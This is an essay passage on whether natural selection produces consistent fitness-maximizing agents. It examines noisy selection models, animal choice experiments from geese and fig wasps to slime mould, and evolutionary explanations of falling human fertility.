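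In simulations with 100,000 individuals, letting fewer reproduce sped up genetic improvement up to a point that depended on the amount of noise, and slowed it beyond that point. Suppose that 100,000 offspring have identical parents, that a typical mutation changes genetic value by one unit, and that typical noise is three units. The best mutation will be worth about 11 units. If only ten offspring may reproduce, an individual needs a visible value (genetic value plus noise) of about 26 to qualify. The individual with the best mutation then needs 15 units of favorable noise, which happens about once in 300 times. If 10,000 may reproduce, the cut-off is about 5, and that individual qualifies 93% of the time.

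Harsh selection still gives a better average in the next generation, because the ten survivors are better than a random ten. The loss comes later, since the population repeatedly discards the rare genotypes that would have been the starting point for further improvement. Talyigás and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of parents in very large populations. Applied to a population of 100,000, it gives roughly these numbers:

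| Noise compared with the effect of mutations | Best number of parents | Share that reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 46 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Three times as large | 316 | 1 in 316 |
| Ten times as large | 12,300 | 1 in 8 |

When noise is smaller than the effects of mutations, there is no such threshold and the harshest selection works best. The formula is only approximate for real population sizes. Talyigás and colleagues found the same two regimes in a version of the model with sexual reproduction. They suggest testing the model on microbes by letting different fractions of a population reproduce after a challenge. Nobody has reported such a test yet.

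The low heritability of fitness in wild animals suggests that their fitness is very noisy, though the model compares noise with new mutations, not with all the genetic differences in a population. Hledík and colleagues cite related work showing that very strict artificial selection can produce faster gains at first but smaller gains in the long run, because it uses up genetic diversity.

This means that the harshness of selection is the wrong thing to measure when assessing the limited-selection explanation. If noise kept animals from becoming clear-cut agents, a closer link between genes and success, larger populations and more generations would have helped, but killing a larger share of each generation might have made the problem worse.

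### From genomes to goals

Natural selection affects goals only indirectly, by changing the frequency of genes. Genes affect how cells grow and connect into a brain, which then learns from its surroundings and makes choices. A person who makes 100 choices a day for 50 years makes about 1.8 million choices, and selection acts on them only through the person's number of descendants. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a neural network's parameters after every small batch of outputs.

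Each of these steps can lose information. Hledík and colleagues prove that selection can't put more information into an organism's traits than into its genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each holding at most two bits, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, more than 10,000 for every bit, so genes can't specify them one by one and can only set up rules by which the brain develops and learns.

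This shortage of information could work for or against clear-cut agency. Robson's argument suggests that when genes can hold little information, selection may favor a general way of comparing options. But a brain that gets most of its structure by learning will pick up goals from its surroundings that selection never tested. People want to win chess tournaments, for example, though no gene specifies chess.

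A mutation is also unlikely to change only the consistency of an animal's choices. One that put hunger and fear on a common scale might also make the animal slower to flee. Selection acts only on a mutation's total effect, so an inconsistency may persist even when removing it would, by itself, give an advantage far above the drift limit.

One idea in *Fruit of Preterition* suggests how selection might overcome this. In many networks inside cells, signals from many sources pass through a small core and out to many destinations. The essay suggests that such networks evolve partly because a connection through the core affects more of the organism, so selection can act on it more effectively. If the same were true of brains, selection might favour a shared mechanism for comparing options because mutations to it would have larger effects. The essay applies the idea to chemical networks and gives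 no evidence about brains.

### How far weak selection explains messy agency

The best support for the limited-selection explanation comes from measurements showing that natural selection is noisy and acts on behaviour indirectly. Genes account for only a small part of the variation in reproductive success, and they affect behaviour through a long chain of development and learning. So if animals turn out to choose inconsistently, that would not show that more precise and direct selection would produce the same inconsistency.

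They give much less support to the idea that there was too little selection. Selection has had enough generations to favour advantages of a hundredth of a percent, and a consistent set of values may require little information. Anyone who attributes a harmful inconsistency to limited selection therefore has to explain why no sequence of mutations removed it. They could argue that every available mutation did other damage, or that the inconsistency did little harm in ancestral conditions. But if every available mutation will always do other damage, more selection won't help, and the structural explanation is correct.

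If drift is the main reason animals choose inconsistently, species with large effective populations should make fewer mistakes that lower their fitness than species with small ones, after allowing for differences in brains and lifespans. If the inconsistency comes from how selection builds brains, population size should make little difference. To test either prediction, biologists would first have to measure how consistently animals choose, since they have far less data on choices than on beak and body lengths.

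## Experiments on how animals choose

Biologists have been experimenting on how animals choose for nearly a century. In some experiments, animals carry out fixed movements that no longer make sense, while in others they come close to the best possible solution to a difficult problem. The experiments that bear most directly on whether animals are clear-cut agents test whether an animal's choices are consistent with one another.

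### Fixed movements and exaggerated eggs

A greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and rolls it back in. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the modern study of animal behaviour, reported that if somebody takes the egg away after she has started, she keeps drawing her bill all the way back to the nest with nothing under it. She does stop making the small sideways movements that keep a real egg from slipping away, so the egg must guide those.

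An animal that was trying to get an egg into a nest would stop when the egg was gone, but the goose keeps going. Her mistake wastes only a few seconds, and eggs hardly ever vanish halfway to the nest, so selection has had little opportunity to correct it.

Tinbergen also found that birds often prefer an exaggerated imitation to the real thing. An oystercatcher, a wading bird, will try to sit on a giant artificial egg and neglect her own. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that a thin red rod with three white bands drew about a quarter more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head.

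Beetles can make a more harmful mistake of this kind. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with beer bottles. Like the females, which have dimpled wing cases, the bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of them had attracted beetles. They saw six males mount bottles in all, and the males stayed until the researchers pulled them off. A wine bottle of a slightly different brown attracted none.

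These beetles were clearly not maximizing their fitness, but their choices were consistent. They approached objects with the right colour, shine and texture, and ignored the wine bottle, which lacked them. A clear-cut agent whose only goal was to mate with the brownest, shiniest, bumpiest object available would behave the same way. The gull chicks and the oystercatcher may also have stable preferences, for red bands and large eggs respectively. The goose is better evidence against a clear goal, because no stable preference about eggs explains why she keeps pulling when there is no egg.

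Philosophers often cite the digger wasp *Sphex* to illustrate how mechanical an apparently intelligent animal can be. A female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre did this forty times with one wasp, and she inspected the burrow every time. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the example famous.

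The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story of the wasp that keeps rechecking its burrow when its cricket is moved, from Fabre's report of 1879 to the last experiment he could find, published in 1985. The results had always been mixed. Fabre himself found that wasps from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Keijzer also argued that the repetition is not a good example of rigidity, because a wasp whose prey has moved has some reason to suspect that something is wrong and check the burrow again. So the most quoted example of a rigid animal shows only that some wasps, in some places, repeat one step for a long time.

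### Crows, starlings and the best solution

Animals do much better at problems that their ancestors faced regularly. Crows on the coast of British Columbia break open whelks, a kind of sea snail, by dropping them on rocks. Flying higher takes more effort but breaks the shell in fewer drops. For instance, if a shell needs ten drops from 3 metres, four from 5 metres or three from 10 metres, the crow has to climb 30, 20 or 30 metres in total. The biologist Reto Zach dropped whelks from various heights and reported in 1979 that the total climb was lowest at around 5 metres. The crows dropped them from a little over 5 metres on average. Zach also found that a shell that had survived many drops was about as likely to break on the next one as a fresh shell. A crow therefore gains nothing by giving up on a whelk that hasn't broken yet, and the crows seldom did.

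In an experiment published in 1984, the zoologist Alex Kacelnik trained wild parent starlings to collect mealworms from a feeder that made them wait longer for each successive worm. A bird deciding whether to stay for one more worm has to weigh the extra wait against the flying time it would save. Suppose the first worm takes 2 seconds, the second 4, the third 6 and so on. The bird then delivers food fastest by leaving with three worms if the round trip to the nest takes 10 seconds, and with six if it takes 40. Kacelnik's starlings brought larger loads from greater distances, close to the numbers that such a calculation predicts.

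A fixed habit explains the crows' behaviour more easily than the starlings', because the starlings' best load depends on how far away the food is. But starlings have always had to bring their chicks food from various distances, so selection may have built a rule for adjusting the load to the distance. Neither experiment can distinguish a bird that follows a well-tuned rule from one that seeks the highest rate of food and works out how to get it.

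### Fig wasps and the frequency of selection

Fig wasps allow a more informative test, because two or more mothers lay eggs in the same fig in almost every generation of some species, but only rarely in related species. A female crawls into a fig, lays her eggs in some of the flowers inside and usually dies there. Her sons mate with the females in the same fig, and the young females then fly off to find figs of their own. If only one mother laid eggs in the fig, brothers compete with each other to mate with their sisters, so most of the sons are wasted.

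In 1967 W. D. Hamilton worked out the best proportion of sons. Suppose two mothers each lay 100 eggs in the same fig, and one of them has 25 sons. The other passes on her genes through her own daughters and through the females her sons mate with. Ignoring inbreeding, her results are as follows.

| Her sons | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 47 | 137 |
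| 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | 83 | 133 |

She does best by also laying 25 sons. In general, when n mothers share a fig, the best proportion of sons is

r = (n − 1)/(2n) × (1 + F)/(1 + 2F)

where F measures how inbred the population is. The second fraction is needed because wasps develop from fertilized eggs into females and from unfertilized eggs into males, and inbreeding therefore makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons. With no inbreeding, the best proportion is 25% for two mothers and 33% for three. With F at 0.2, it falls to 21% and 29%. A lone mother should lay only as many sons as it takes to mate with all her daughters and cut a way out of the fig.

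Edward Allen Herre developed the theory to separate the effects of competition between sons from those of inbreeding. *Sex ratio adjustment in fig wasps* (Herre 1985) reported that females of three species adjusted their sex ratios to both. *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (Herre 1987) extended the comparison to thirteen species and concentrated on figs with one or two mothers. Because the mothers usually die inside, a researcher can open a fig shortly before the young wasps leave and count the dead mothers and their offspring of each sex. The same counts show how often mothers of each species share figs in nature, so Herre could compare how well a species did in a situation with how often its ancestors had probably faced it.

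All thirteen species broadly agreed with the theory. According to Pentz's (2020) thesis on fig wasps, Herre found that species departed most from the best sex ratio when the number of mothers was one they seldom encountered. Species whose females mostly lay alone changed their sex ratio less when other mothers were present. The sex ratio changed most between one mother and two in species that regularly encountered both.

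Herre and two colleagues later compared 15 species in *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios* (2001). They again found the fewest departures from predicted sex ratios, and the least variation between individual wasps, in the most common situations. Closely related species were not noticeably similar in either respect, which suggests that sex ratios evolve quickly relative to the formation of new species. Across 16 species in Panama, the sex ratios of lone mothers likewise varied less in species whose females laid alone more often.

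A rough calculation shows why the frequency of sharing figs should matter. Greeff and Newman (2010) estimated that departures from the best sex ratio reduced the fitness of mothers in one species by a median of 1%. Suppose that a mistake in a shared fig also reduces fitness by 1%. In a species whose mothers share figs half the time, the average loss is 0.5%. In a species whose mothers share one time in 200, it is 0.005%, which is below the 0.01% threshold at which selection becomes reliable in a population with an effective size of 10,000. Selection can therefore refine the response in the first species but hardly at all in the second.

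### How much the wasps adjust

Fig wasps' sex ratios fit the theory less closely than early accounts suggested. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared the formula with 36 data sets on 25 species. In figs with three mothers, 17 of 20 species produced fewer sons than predicted. The average shortfall was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 in figs with two mothers. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact. For example, many larvae die before researchers can count them, and in at least one species more sons than daughters die.

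Greeff and Kjellberg also doubt that most wasps need to count their rivals. Mothers usually lay most of their sons first and then mostly daughters. Suppose a mother lays 20 sons followed by 180 daughters. Alone in a fig, she produces 10% sons. If a rival takes up so much room that she can lay only 100 eggs, she produces 20% sons, which is close to the best proportion for two mothers, without changing her behaviour. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, killed mothers of five species after an hour of egg-laying and found that 66% to 70% of their offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% for mothers who completed their lives.

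Crowding can't be the whole explanation, since in thirteen species each mother lays more sons when she shares a fig with other females. In two species, experimenters put a fertile mother into a fig with a female that could not produce offspring, because they had cut off her egg-laying organ or sterilized her eggs with radiation. The fertile mother still laid more sons. But the response depends on narrow cues. Mothers of one of these species respond to a second wasp that enters within half an hour and ignore one that enters four hours later. Mothers of another species lay more sons when they share a fig with wasps of a different species, whose males will never compete to mate with their daughters.

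Small errors also reduce fitness very little. In a population where sons make up half of every mother's eggs, a lone mother who lays 10% sons gains 80% in fitness. But once two mothers both lay close to the best proportion, more precision adds little. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that if the best number of sons out of 210 eggs is 45, laying anywhere from 42 to 48 lowers fitness by no more than about 0.1%.

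Despite these doubts, the comparison between species is some of the best direct evidence from animals for the limited-selection explanation, because responses are more accurate where selection acted on them more often. Greeff and Kjellberg accept part of this, since they think it unrealistic to expect accurate sex ratios from two mothers sharing a fig in a species where mothers almost never share.

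But this accuracy does not carry over from common situations to rare ones. A wasp that aimed at having as many descendants as possible, and could work out how, would adjust its sex ratio in an unusual fig as well as in a familiar one. Greeff and Kjellberg object to tests with unnatural numbers of mothers, or with sisters in species where sisters never meet. They argue that selection has never acted in those conditions, so a wrong sex ratio there can't show that selection failed. They are right about selection, but unfamiliar situations are the informative ones for the question of agency, and the wasps' performance in them suggests a collection of tuned responses. We would expect this of so small a brain, so the result can't be extended with much confidence to animals that plan.

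### Jays, bees and slime mould

Researchers can test whether an animal's choices are consistent without knowing what it is trying to achieve. They usually test two requirements of rational choice, transitivity and regularity. Transitivity requires that an animal that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c, which the traveller with the taxis did not. Regularity requires that adding an option never makes an animal more likely to choose one of the options it already had. Bateson and colleagues (2002) explain that regularity is a special case of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a poor option should not change an animal's relative preference between the better ones.

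Waite (2001), in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays*, tested transitivity in birds that store food for the winter. The jays had to go into a tube to reach raisins. Option a was one raisin 28 centimetres inside, b was two raisins at 42 centimetres and c was three raisins at 56 centimetres. The jays preferred a to b and b to c, but they did not prefer a to c. Waite concluded that a was worth less to them when the alternative was c than when it was b. He cites a 1994 study by Sharoni Shafir in which some honeybees had intransitive preferences between artificial flowers.

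Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees and gray jays*, then tested whether adding a third option changes how animals choose between the first two. The jays' options again differed in the amount of food and its distance into a tube. In both species, the third option changed the animals' relative preference between the original two, as it often does in people. Shafir and colleagues concluded that animals are subject to such effects even though they evolved to make good decisions, and that biologists should include these effects in models of decision-making.

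Results from other species are mixed. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, offered hummingbirds two feeding options and then added a third that was worse than both. Seven birds violated regularity, and six of them chose the best option more often when the worst was available. Bateson (2002) gave starlings a choice between a constant number of food pellets and two kinds of variable reward. The starlings violated neither transitivity nor regularity, though they preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly when all three options were present.

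In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman ran the same kind of test on a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads over its food and has no nervous system. Slime moulds avoid light, which harms them. When offered a lit patch with more oatmeal and a dark patch with less, the slime mould chose each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a second dark patch with very little oatmeal, it chose the original dark patch about three times as often as the lit one. Its preferences between pairs of patches were transitive.

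Morgan and colleagues (2012) list similar context effects in mammals, birds, social insects and slime moulds. This range suggests that organisms often choose by comparing options with each other, rather than by giving each a fixed value, and that they do not need a brain to do so. But these experiments use options that an organism values about equally, which makes inconsistency easy to see. If a slime mould is indifferent between two patches, it loses nothing by its own standard when a third patch tips it towards one of them, so there is little selection against the inconsistency.

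### When the best choice looks inconsistent

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and their colleagues at the University of Bristol have built models in which animals that maximize fitness violate these requirements. In several of the models, an option available now is likely to be available again, so the other options affect the animal's future as well as its present choice. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how.

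Suppose a well-fed bird has to survive a winter. It spends each half of the winter in one place and can move in between. It dies if a predator catches it or if it finds no food all winter.

| Place | Chance of escaping predators in half a winter | Chance of finding food in half a winter |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 100% | 20% |
| Meadow | 75% | 50% |
| Riverbank | 70% | 80% |

If the bird finds food in the first half, it should spend the second half in the safest place it can reach. If it is still hungry, it should go wherever it has the best chance of both eating and escaping. That chance is 20% in the thicket, 37.5% in the meadow and 56% on the riverbank. If it can reach only the thicket and the meadow, and starts in the thicket, its chance of surviving the winter is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375, or 50%. If it starts in the meadow, its chance is 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375), or 51.6%. The same calculation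 gives the rest of this table.

| Places it can reach | Starts in thicket | Starts in meadow | Starts on riverbank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thicket and meadow | 50.0% | 51.6% | |
| Meadow and riverbank | | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Thicket and riverbank | 64.8% | | 63.8% |
| All three | 64.8% | 58.5% | 63.8% |

A bird that maximizes its chance of survival can have circular preferences, choosing the meadow over the thicket, the riverbank over the meadow, and the thicket over the riverbank. It can also violate regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The bird never starts in the thicket when only the thicket and the meadow are available, but always starts there when the riverbank is added.

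The bird nevertheless has one unchanging goal. When it chooses the thicket, it is choosing a plan that is much better if the riverbank is there to fall back on. Nobody could exploit the bird by charging it for each move round the circle, as the taxis exploit the traveller, because if it were offered all three places it would choose the thicket and stay with that plan. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, an online post about one of the Bristol papers, makes the general point that someone who prefers A to B when more B is likely to be available later need not always prefer A to B.

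An animal's condition can have a similar effect. Nevai and colleagues (2007) discuss an experiment in which gray jays became more willing to face danger for food after researchers added to their hoards, although they seemed to need food less. They explain this with a version of Houston and McNamara's theory, in which the best tradeoff between food and safety depends on what the animal already has. Suppose one more meal raises a jay's chance of surviving the winter from 10% to 10.3% when its hoard is small, and from 40% to 50% when its hoard is larger. If getting the meal carries a 5% risk of death, the jay with the small hoard should refuse it, because its chance of survival would fall to about 9.8% (95% of 10.3%). The jay with the larger hoard should accept, because its chance would rise to 47.5% (95% of 50%).

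A third option can also appear to change an animal's preferences by changing how hungry the animal is. In an experiment with starlings, the third option altered how much the birds ate, and their preference between the original options changed too. When the experimenters gave extra food to equalize what the birds ate, the change in preference disappeared. Some reported violations may therefore reflect hunger. Others are harder to explain this way, and the starling result does not show that hunger explains the results for the bees and the slime mould.

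Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, argue that selection should make organisms give bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies. They use the example of herders in northern Kenya, whose goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds but suffer more in droughts. A household that keeps mostly camels with some goats has a nearly 70% chance of lasting over the long term, compared with 0.4% for one that keeps only goats.

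Pessimism about a gamble's odds can be adaptive because growth multiplies across generations, as in Brennan and Lo's model of shared risks. If a gamble gives a lineage four offspring per parent in half of all generations and one in the other half, the average is 2.5 but the long-run growth factor is 2. An organism that acts as though the good outcome had a probability of one third will value the gamble at 4 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = 2, which matches the long-run growth factor. Such pessimism is also a standard explanation of the choices in the Allais paradox. Price and Jones think the best amount of pessimism depends on the gambles an organism faces. An organism whose ancestors faced different gambles could therefore misjudge the ones it meets now.

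### Economic and biological rationality

Kacelnik distinguishes several meanings of "rational" that these debates tend to mix. Economists call a creature rational if its choices are consistent enough to maximize some quantity, whatever it is. Biological rationality means choosing what maximizes inclusive fitness in the circumstances in which the species evolved. Philosophers and psychologists often mean that a creature reached its beliefs by sound reasoning. A person who consistently trades everything for ice cream is rational in the economist's sense but not the biologist's. The bird in the winter example is rational in the biologist's sense but seems irrational to an economist who records only which place it picks.

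Crisp agency is close to economic rationality, but it also requires that the same goal explain choices in new situations. Intransitive choices therefore count against crisp agency only if the experimenter has described the options as the animal faces them. For the jay, a full description would include how hungry it is, how dangerous the tube seems and what it expects to find on its next visit. If its choices were still intransitive with all of these held constant, no fixed ranking of the options could explain them. So far, the experiments show only that jays do not assign a fixed value to "one raisin at 28 centimetres". This rules out a very simple kind of agent, which few people who expect strong selection to produce crisp agents had in mind.

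But a theorist who can add any expectation or bodily state to the description can make any choice consistent, so defenders of the Bristol explanation need to say in advance which expectations matter. In the winter example, the circular preferences depend on the bird being able to return to the place it did not choose. If experimenters taught birds that rejected options never come back, these preferences should disappear in a bird that is working towards survival. If the preferences persisted after long training, the bird would be following a rule that was useful to its ancestors, and its choices would be inconsistent in a way that matters for agency.

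Laboratory settings make the results harder to interpret. In nature, a foraging animal usually meets one item at a time and decides whether to take it or keep looking. An experimenter who presents two or three options side by side, dozens of times in a row, may be prompting the animal to use a rule that selection shaped for a different problem. For example, a jay may treat a row of tubes as a sign of how rich its surroundings are, an inference that could work well in a forest but mislead it in an aviary. Such a mistake doesn't show whether the jay would choose inconsistently among foods in the wild.

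But a clear-cut agent is supposed to stay consistent in new situations, so these tests are not unfair merely because they are artificial. If an animal can learn how the aviary works and still chooses inconsistently, its rules have not adapted to a goal that holds across settings. To distinguish that failure from ignorance, experimenters must give the animal enough experience to learn what each option brings, keep its hunger constant, and offer options that differ enough for a mistake to leave it worse off.

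## What human fertility shows

Humans are the animals most likely to be fitness-maximizers, because they can understand what fitness is, plan for decades, and see how many children their neighbours raise. Most also live in conditions their ancestors never faced, where an animal aiming at fitness should act differently from one executing old adaptations.

### Whether counting children is evidence

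In the 1970s and 1980s Richard Alexander, Paul Turke and others tested whether people behave in ways that raise their fitness in present conditions. Turke and Betzig (1985) took a census of Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll whose 446 inhabitants lived on taro, breadfruit and fish much as they had for centuries. The islanders valued and sought wealth and status, and those who had them tended to have more children. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of Amazonia, men who had killed someone had more children on average than men of similar age who had not. Alexander thought that culture had historically served the genes "much more closely than we might have imagined", though he did not claim that it always does.

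In 1990 the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* published a dispute about this work. Symons argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that counting people's children reveals almost nothing about how their minds are built. If fever fights infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have the fewest children, because they were the sickest. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would study eyesight by comparing their family sizes. Tooby and Cosmides added that once a gene has spread to everyone, it no longer causes differences between people, so comparing how many children people have will miss most of what selection has built.

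Turke replied that such studies help us understand consciousness, which he thought evolved as a way to deal with new conditions by imagining social scenarios. Symons thought this claim was compatible with almost any evidence. If people behaved adaptively, Turke could credit their imagination, but if they did not, nobody would conclude that people have no imagination.

Symons gives the example of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, which had reached them only recently, and smoking badly damaged their health. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who spent eleven hours getting a twelve-hour supply. They walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and Efe men with fewer goods were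 less successful in getting wives.

A researcher who expects behaviour to be adaptive must look for a hidden benefit of smoking. Symons sees no puzzle, because the drugs act on brain systems that evolved before the Efe had tobacco, and he thinks studying the smokers can help scientists understand those systems. But misdirected behaviour can also be single-minded. An Efe man who regularly gives up food, goods and marriage prospects for tobacco resembles the imaginary creature that wanted only sweetness, unless he also wishes he could stop.

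Symons is right that we can rarely identify a mechanism by counting children. But reproduction in new conditions is a good test of whether people aim at fitness, and Symons uses it as one. He observes that most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they could. They know they could have more because they see couples of ordinary means with very large families.

### Wealth and children

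*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes two changes in European fertility. Between the later nineteenth century and about 1970, the typical number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three. Women then began to have their first child later, at around 30 in some countries rather than by 25, and fertility often fell below two children per woman. Fertility fell as people became richer, whereas most animals have more young when resources are plentiful.

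In small-scale societies like Ifaluk, wealthier people often have more children. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that this link is often missing or reversed where people depend on markets. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed data from modern cities and found that people with more wealth, success or measured ability generally had fewer children. The exception was the generation that had its children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining pointed out that evolutionary researchers had mostly relied on that generation when claiming that successful people leave more descendants.

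His pattern does not hold everywhere. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers in 18 cohorts of military conscripts. Men in the lowest category of cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest category had 0.14 more. The direction of the link therefore depends on the country, the period and the sex. But the number of children matters more than the direction, since a rich man who wanted as many descendants as possible would have more than two children even if his poorer brother had only one.

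Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, found that social status did not predict how many children men had in a representative sample from an industrial society. Status did predict how many children they might have had, as estimated from how often they had sex, and accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, status still brings men more sex, as it does in many traditional societies, but contraception keeps the sex from producing children. This is what one would expect if men want status and sex for their own sake, since men who wanted them for the sake of descendants would stop using contraception.

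### Whether small families win in later generations

A fitness-maximizer might still choose a small family if its children, being richer and better educated, went on to have more children themselves. The effect would have to be large. If two children have 1.8 children each, there are 3.6 grandchildren, and a third child would reduce that number only if the three then averaged fewer than 1.2 children each.

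In a 1995 study, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested whether men with a moderate number of children had the most grandchildren. They interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993 and found that a moderate number did not lead to the most grandchildren. Men with larger families had children with less education and lower incomes, but these men did not have fewer grandchildren than men with smaller families. Ulrich Mueller reached a similar conclusion in 2001 from data on American military personnel and German doctors.

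Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for much longer. They used national registers to trace the descendants, up to 2009, of nearly all the babies born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Of 14,192 babies, 13,672 remained in the study.

Children born into small families did better in school and had higher incomes as adults, as did children born into families of high social position. A small family helped most when the parents were already well off. These advantages lasted into later generations but faded, with each factor explaining a smaller share of the differences in education.

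| Generation | Explained by the original parents' social position | Explained by the original parents' number of children |
|---|---|---|
| The babies | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Their children | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Their grandchildren | 1.6% | 0.3% |

None of this led to extra descendants. The number of grandchildren rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, up to the largest families, yet people had only 1.7 children on average.

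Because some great-grandchildren were not yet born in 2009, Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. For each living descendant, they multiplied the number of further children expected by the descendant's relatedness to that person, then added the results. A woman with four grandchildren expected to have one more child each, and three newborn great-grandchildren expected to have 1.9 each, would have an estimated fitness of 4 × 1 × ¼ + 3 × 1.9 × ⅛, or about 1.7. Estimated fitness also rose steadily with a person's number of children (correlation 0.84). Some of this correlation is built into the measure, since most of the descendants still young enough to have children were grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

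One weakness of this evidence is that people who had five children may have been healthier or more happily married than people who had two, so a couple who stopped at two might not have done as well with five. Biologists can test this in birds by adding eggs to nests, but they can't do the equivalent with people. These differences would have to be very large to reverse the result, though, and Goodman and colleagues found no sign that growing up in a large family reduced people's later marriage or fertility.

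The Swedish families also lived through an unusually safe century. In 1999 James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed that high status helps a family line in rare disasters, when poor families die out and rich ones survive. If a poor line grows by 30% in each generation while a rich one stays the same size, the poor line is about 14 times as large after ten generations. The rich line then catches up only if its members are about 14 times as likely to survive the disaster. Famines may sometimes have been that unequal. But the Swedish advantages in education had mostly faded by the third generation, which makes it harder for a family to keep its status until the next famine.

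### Why people have fewer children

Evolutionary researchers have offered several explanations of low fertility.

| Explanation | Why fertility fell | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | Contraception separated sex from reproduction | Fertility falls as contraception spreads, while people go on pursuing sex and status |
| Investment in fewer children | Education and skills began to pay more, and parents responded | Fertility falls first where education pays most, and children from small families earn more but do not have more children |
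| Long-run advantage | Inherited wealth eventually leads to more descendants | Small families overtake large ones in later generations |
| Cultural transmission | People copy the family sizes of those around them | Small families spread through social networks, even to people who gain nothing from them |

The Albuquerque and Swedish results count against a long-run advantage, at least over the generations that researchers have followed. The changed environment explains Pérusse's result, but modern contraception arrived too late to have started the decline in fertility, which began between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, and early in the nineteenth century in France. Couples must have wanted fewer children and found other ways to avoid having them.

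Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) explain in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* why people might have wanted fewer children. Foragers need many years to learn to hunt and to find difficult foods, so selection made human parents sensitive to how much their children would gain from more support. In a foraging society, extra food also leads to extra births without anyone planning it, because a well-nourished woman conceives sooner. Foragers who aimed to produce as much food as possible over a lifetime therefore tended to maximize their fitness.

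Money broke this connection, since no bodily process turns savings into pregnancies. Wages came to depend more on education, and parents still responded to the returns on investing in children by spending more on each one. A couple with 120 units to spend on children can afford six at 20 units each, but only two at 60. Falling child mortality had a similar effect, because more of the children born survived to need food and schooling. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children stopped working to help support themselves and that relatives who might have helped raise them became more scattered.

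This explanation predicts the Swedish results better than the others, including the larger benefit of small families among the well-off. It explains less well why fertility falls below two. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that most people still want about two children, but that educated people spend longer training and choosing a partner, and some then find it is too late to have two.

Cultural transmission probably also contributed. Historians of the European decline have found that provinces sharing a language often began limiting births at about the same time, even when some were much more industrial than others. Researchers who tested both ideas on the same women found support for each. Women who expected to invest heavily in each child had fewer children, but the behaviour of other women in a woman's social network also predicted when she started a family and how many children she had.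 *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* separates the start of low fertility from its spread and persistence, and different explanations may apply to different stages. For example, returns on education might persuade the first families to have fewer children, and their neighbours might then copy them.

In each of these explanations, people pursue something other than fitness, but the explanations differ in how fixed that goal is. A liking for sex or a concern for children's prospects could be much the same everywhere, whereas an ideal family size copied from neighbours can change within a generation.

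### Selection today

Natural selection continues in low-fertility populations, and it may act on the wish for children more strongly than before. When couples could not easily prevent pregnancy, a strong sex drive produced children whether or not they wanted them. Where contraception works, wanting children matters much more.

In 2015 Felix Tropf and colleagues compared the DNA of 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands. They estimated that common genetic variants explained about 10% of the differences in the number of children women had, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. Fisher's theorem can be used to estimate roughly how fast selection would raise that number. If women have two children on average with a variance of 1.7, the additive genetic variance is 0.17, and dividing it by the average gives a rise of about 0.085 children per generation. At that rate selection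 would add half a child in six generations, or around 170 years, if nothing else changed.

During the first European transition, fertility fell by roughly half a child per generation, about six times as fast as selection would raise it in this example. Selection can also change direction. Vining's review implies that, to the extent that success was genetic, selection favoured it for a few decades in the mid-twentieth century and acted against it before and after.

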